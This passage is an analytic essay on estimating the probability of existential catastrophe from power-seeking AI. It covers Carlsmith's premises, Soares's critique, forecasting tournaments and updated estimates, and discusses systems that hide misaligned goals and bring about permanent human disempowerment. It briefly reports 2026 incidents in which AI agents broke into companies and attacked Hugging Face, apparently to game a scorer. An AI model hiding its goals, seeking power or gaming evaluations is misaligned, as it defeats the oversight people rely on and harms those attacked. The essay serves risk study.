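Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44 per cent, yet he gave 65 per cent overall, partly because he distrusts the method of multiplying step probabilities. Soares explains the objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near one half, so an argument with *n* steps ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever its subject. Six steps give 1.6 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent. Carlsmith's appendix has a three-step version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which comes to about 5 per cent, as his six-step version does. This agreement did not reassure Soares, because 5 per cent lies between the 1.6 and 12.5 per cent that the method tends to produce.

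Soares also showed that the method lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome requires more steps. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone trying to look uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which leaves a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. These are not his own numbers.

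Carlsmith replied that some events do require several separate things to happen. He thought that for a catastrophe to occur, AI must arrive, alignment must be hard, and people must fail to cope, and that someone can reasonably doubt each for different reasons. He also pointed out that humanity might survive without meeting all three of Soares's requirements. For example, a research community that is not especially competent could still solve an easy problem.

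Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the correct total if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Otherwise, the error can be large. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that systems with wrong goals turn out to be good at hiding them. If they do, difficulty, damage and disempowerment have probabilities of 85, 95 and 85 per cent, because the systems look safe to deploy and people discover the fault too late. If they don't, the probabilities are 25, 55 and 25 per cent. The weighted averages are still Carlsmith's 40, 65 and 40 per cent, but all three premises are now true together about 20 per cent of the time instead of 10. With his other numbers unchanged, the total rises from 5.1 to nearly 10 per cent.

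The total rises because each premise that comes true makes the hidden case more likely. The probability of that case rises from 25 to 53 per cent once the difficulty premise is true, and to 66 per cent once the damage has also occurred. A forecaster who accounted for this would give damage 76 per cent and disempowerment 65 per cent. Carlsmith told Soares that he had been thinking of revising his estimate for disempowerment for a similar reason, since in a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage, other things have probably gone wrong too.

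A hidden fault would also undermine all five conditions that the reassuring argument needs. It would not show early, and developers would not recognise it. They would get no warning until the system acted. Training against visible misbehaviour would leave the fault in place, and rivals would see no reason to hold back.

Shared causes can also improve the odds. In the earlier illustration, five independent conditions, each with a 90 per cent chance, all held 59 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that one fault in five is hidden, and that each condition holds 58 per cent of the time for hidden faults and 98 per cent for visible ones. Each still holds 90 per cent of the time on average, but all five now hold 74 per cent of the time. However, failures are also more likely to occur together, and the chance that three or more conditions fail rises from under 1 per cent to about 7 per cent. Developers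 might survive a single failure, because a quick repair can make up for a late discovery, but they would have little to fall back on if three conditions failed at once. Soares is therefore right that shared causes raise the chance that all the steps towards disaster occur, but the same is true of the steps towards safety.

### Asking people for the total

Forecasters can estimate the total risk directly instead of breaking it into steps. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity and were paid for persuading others, though few people changed their minds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The two groups differed most over AI. The median AI expert gave a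 3 per cent chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent.

The experts were not a random sample. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out. The wording of a question could also affect the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought this would affect tournament participants less, since they had more practice with probabilities. Small percentages from people without that practice mean little.

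In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute later checked the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

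This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' views on how fast AI will progress, and therefore on how much warning people would have. It is a weaker reason to discount their views on whether people could contain a failure, which no benchmark measures. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk.

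For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people on opposite sides of the disagreement. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants then looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. The worried group mainly wanted to know how alignment research would go. The sceptics wanted to see whether lethal technologies would develop and whether AI would demonstrate harmful power-seeking. The gap between the groups' estimates was smaller for longer periods, so part of their disagreement was about timing.

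The 2026 break-ins come close to what the sceptics were looking for. But given METR's finding about the agents' interest in the scorer, a sceptic could fairly call the attack on Hugging Face large-scale cheating rather than an attempt to gain power for its own sake.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that included a question about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population.

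Carlsmith and the survey estimated the probability of different events. His total would include a permanent loss of human control that killed few people, which the survey's would not. A pandemic that killed a billion people before ending would count in the survey's total but might not count in his. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) raises the same problem with "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for such estimates, and adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

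### The lowest and highest estimates

Thorstad's estimate is about one chance in 4.5 million. Nearly all of the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from two premises, difficulty, which he puts at 0.1 per cent, and disempowerment, which he puts at 0.5 per cent. Using Carlsmith's 40 per cent for both would raise his total to 0.7 per cent. Thorstad wanted a clearer account of what planning and awareness of power require, and a stronger positive argument that AI systems would seek power. He was also sceptical that people would lose power permanently. Bales and colleagues cite him among those who question whether the risk is high enough to take seriously, even as an unlikely one.

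He is right to ask for a better argument. Power is useful for most goals, but this does not show that training will produce systems that pursue any goal far enough to need power. However, a weak argument for a claim is a reason to be uncertain about it, and 0.1 per cent means near-certainty that the claim is false. That estimate is hard to defend now that developers have released useful models with known faults and struggled to remove them.

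Soares gives several reasons for his much higher estimates. He expects AI to arrive soon and does not expect researchers to solve alignment in the short time between building such systems and the end of the world. He notes that natural selection trained humans hard to reproduce and they still invented condoms, so training an AI hard toward a goal may not make it pursue that goal. He also thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, because microscopic machines built from a plan that is 90 per cent right would not have 90 per cent of the effect. AI could therefore go from harmless to fatal with little in between. People would then get few large warnings, and he expects them to waste any that come.

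Carlsmith answered that early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet before anyone crossed an ocean, and that developers will likewise learn from limited deployments and can withdraw a system when it misbehaves. He expected a huge backlash if an AI killed 50 million people before being stopped. Soares agreed that a backlash might work but thought such an event too unlikely. One reader of the exchange was sympathetic to Soares's view of how training could fail, but saw no argument strong enough to justify more than 95 per cent confidence in it, given how little anyone understands such systems. That criticism seems right, and it also applies to high confidence that training won't fail this way.

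Both extremes depend mainly on whether training will usually give capable systems goals that lead them to seek power, and on whether people could still stop those systems after a serious failure. Foresight matters most to the first question, and slow progress to the second.

### Which numbers are out of date

The arrival premise has changed most since 2021. Systems that plan and act for hours, break into companies and outperform nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics either meet Carlsmith's description or come close to it. Wallace gave such systems a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2070, Aschenbrenner 25 and Garfinkel 30. If that chance is raised to 95 per cent and their other numbers stay the same, Aschenbrenner's risk estimate rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent, Garfinkel's from 0.4 to 1.3 and Wallace's from 2 to 16. Wallace's rises most because he thought failures would be very damaging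 if such systems ever came. He had suspected that nobody could build them without first learning a lot about how to give AI its goals, but developers have largely built them without learning this.

Companies' heavy spending on AI agents has also removed most of the doubt about incentives. Setting both arrival and incentives to 95 per cent in Carlsmith's 2021 estimate gives a total risk of 8.9 per cent. His figure for difficulty also allowed for about 50 years of research before 2070, but developers will have far less time if dangerous systems arrive within a few years. Raising difficulty from 40 to 60 per cent for this reason would bring the total to 13 per cent, close to the figure he reached in 2022 by his own reasoning.

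Events have tested the damage and disempowerment premises much less. The incidents of 2026 caused far less than a trillion dollars in damage, and people regained control each time. This fits the superforecasters' belief that people can contain failures, but the agents involved were not trying to keep long-term control of anything.
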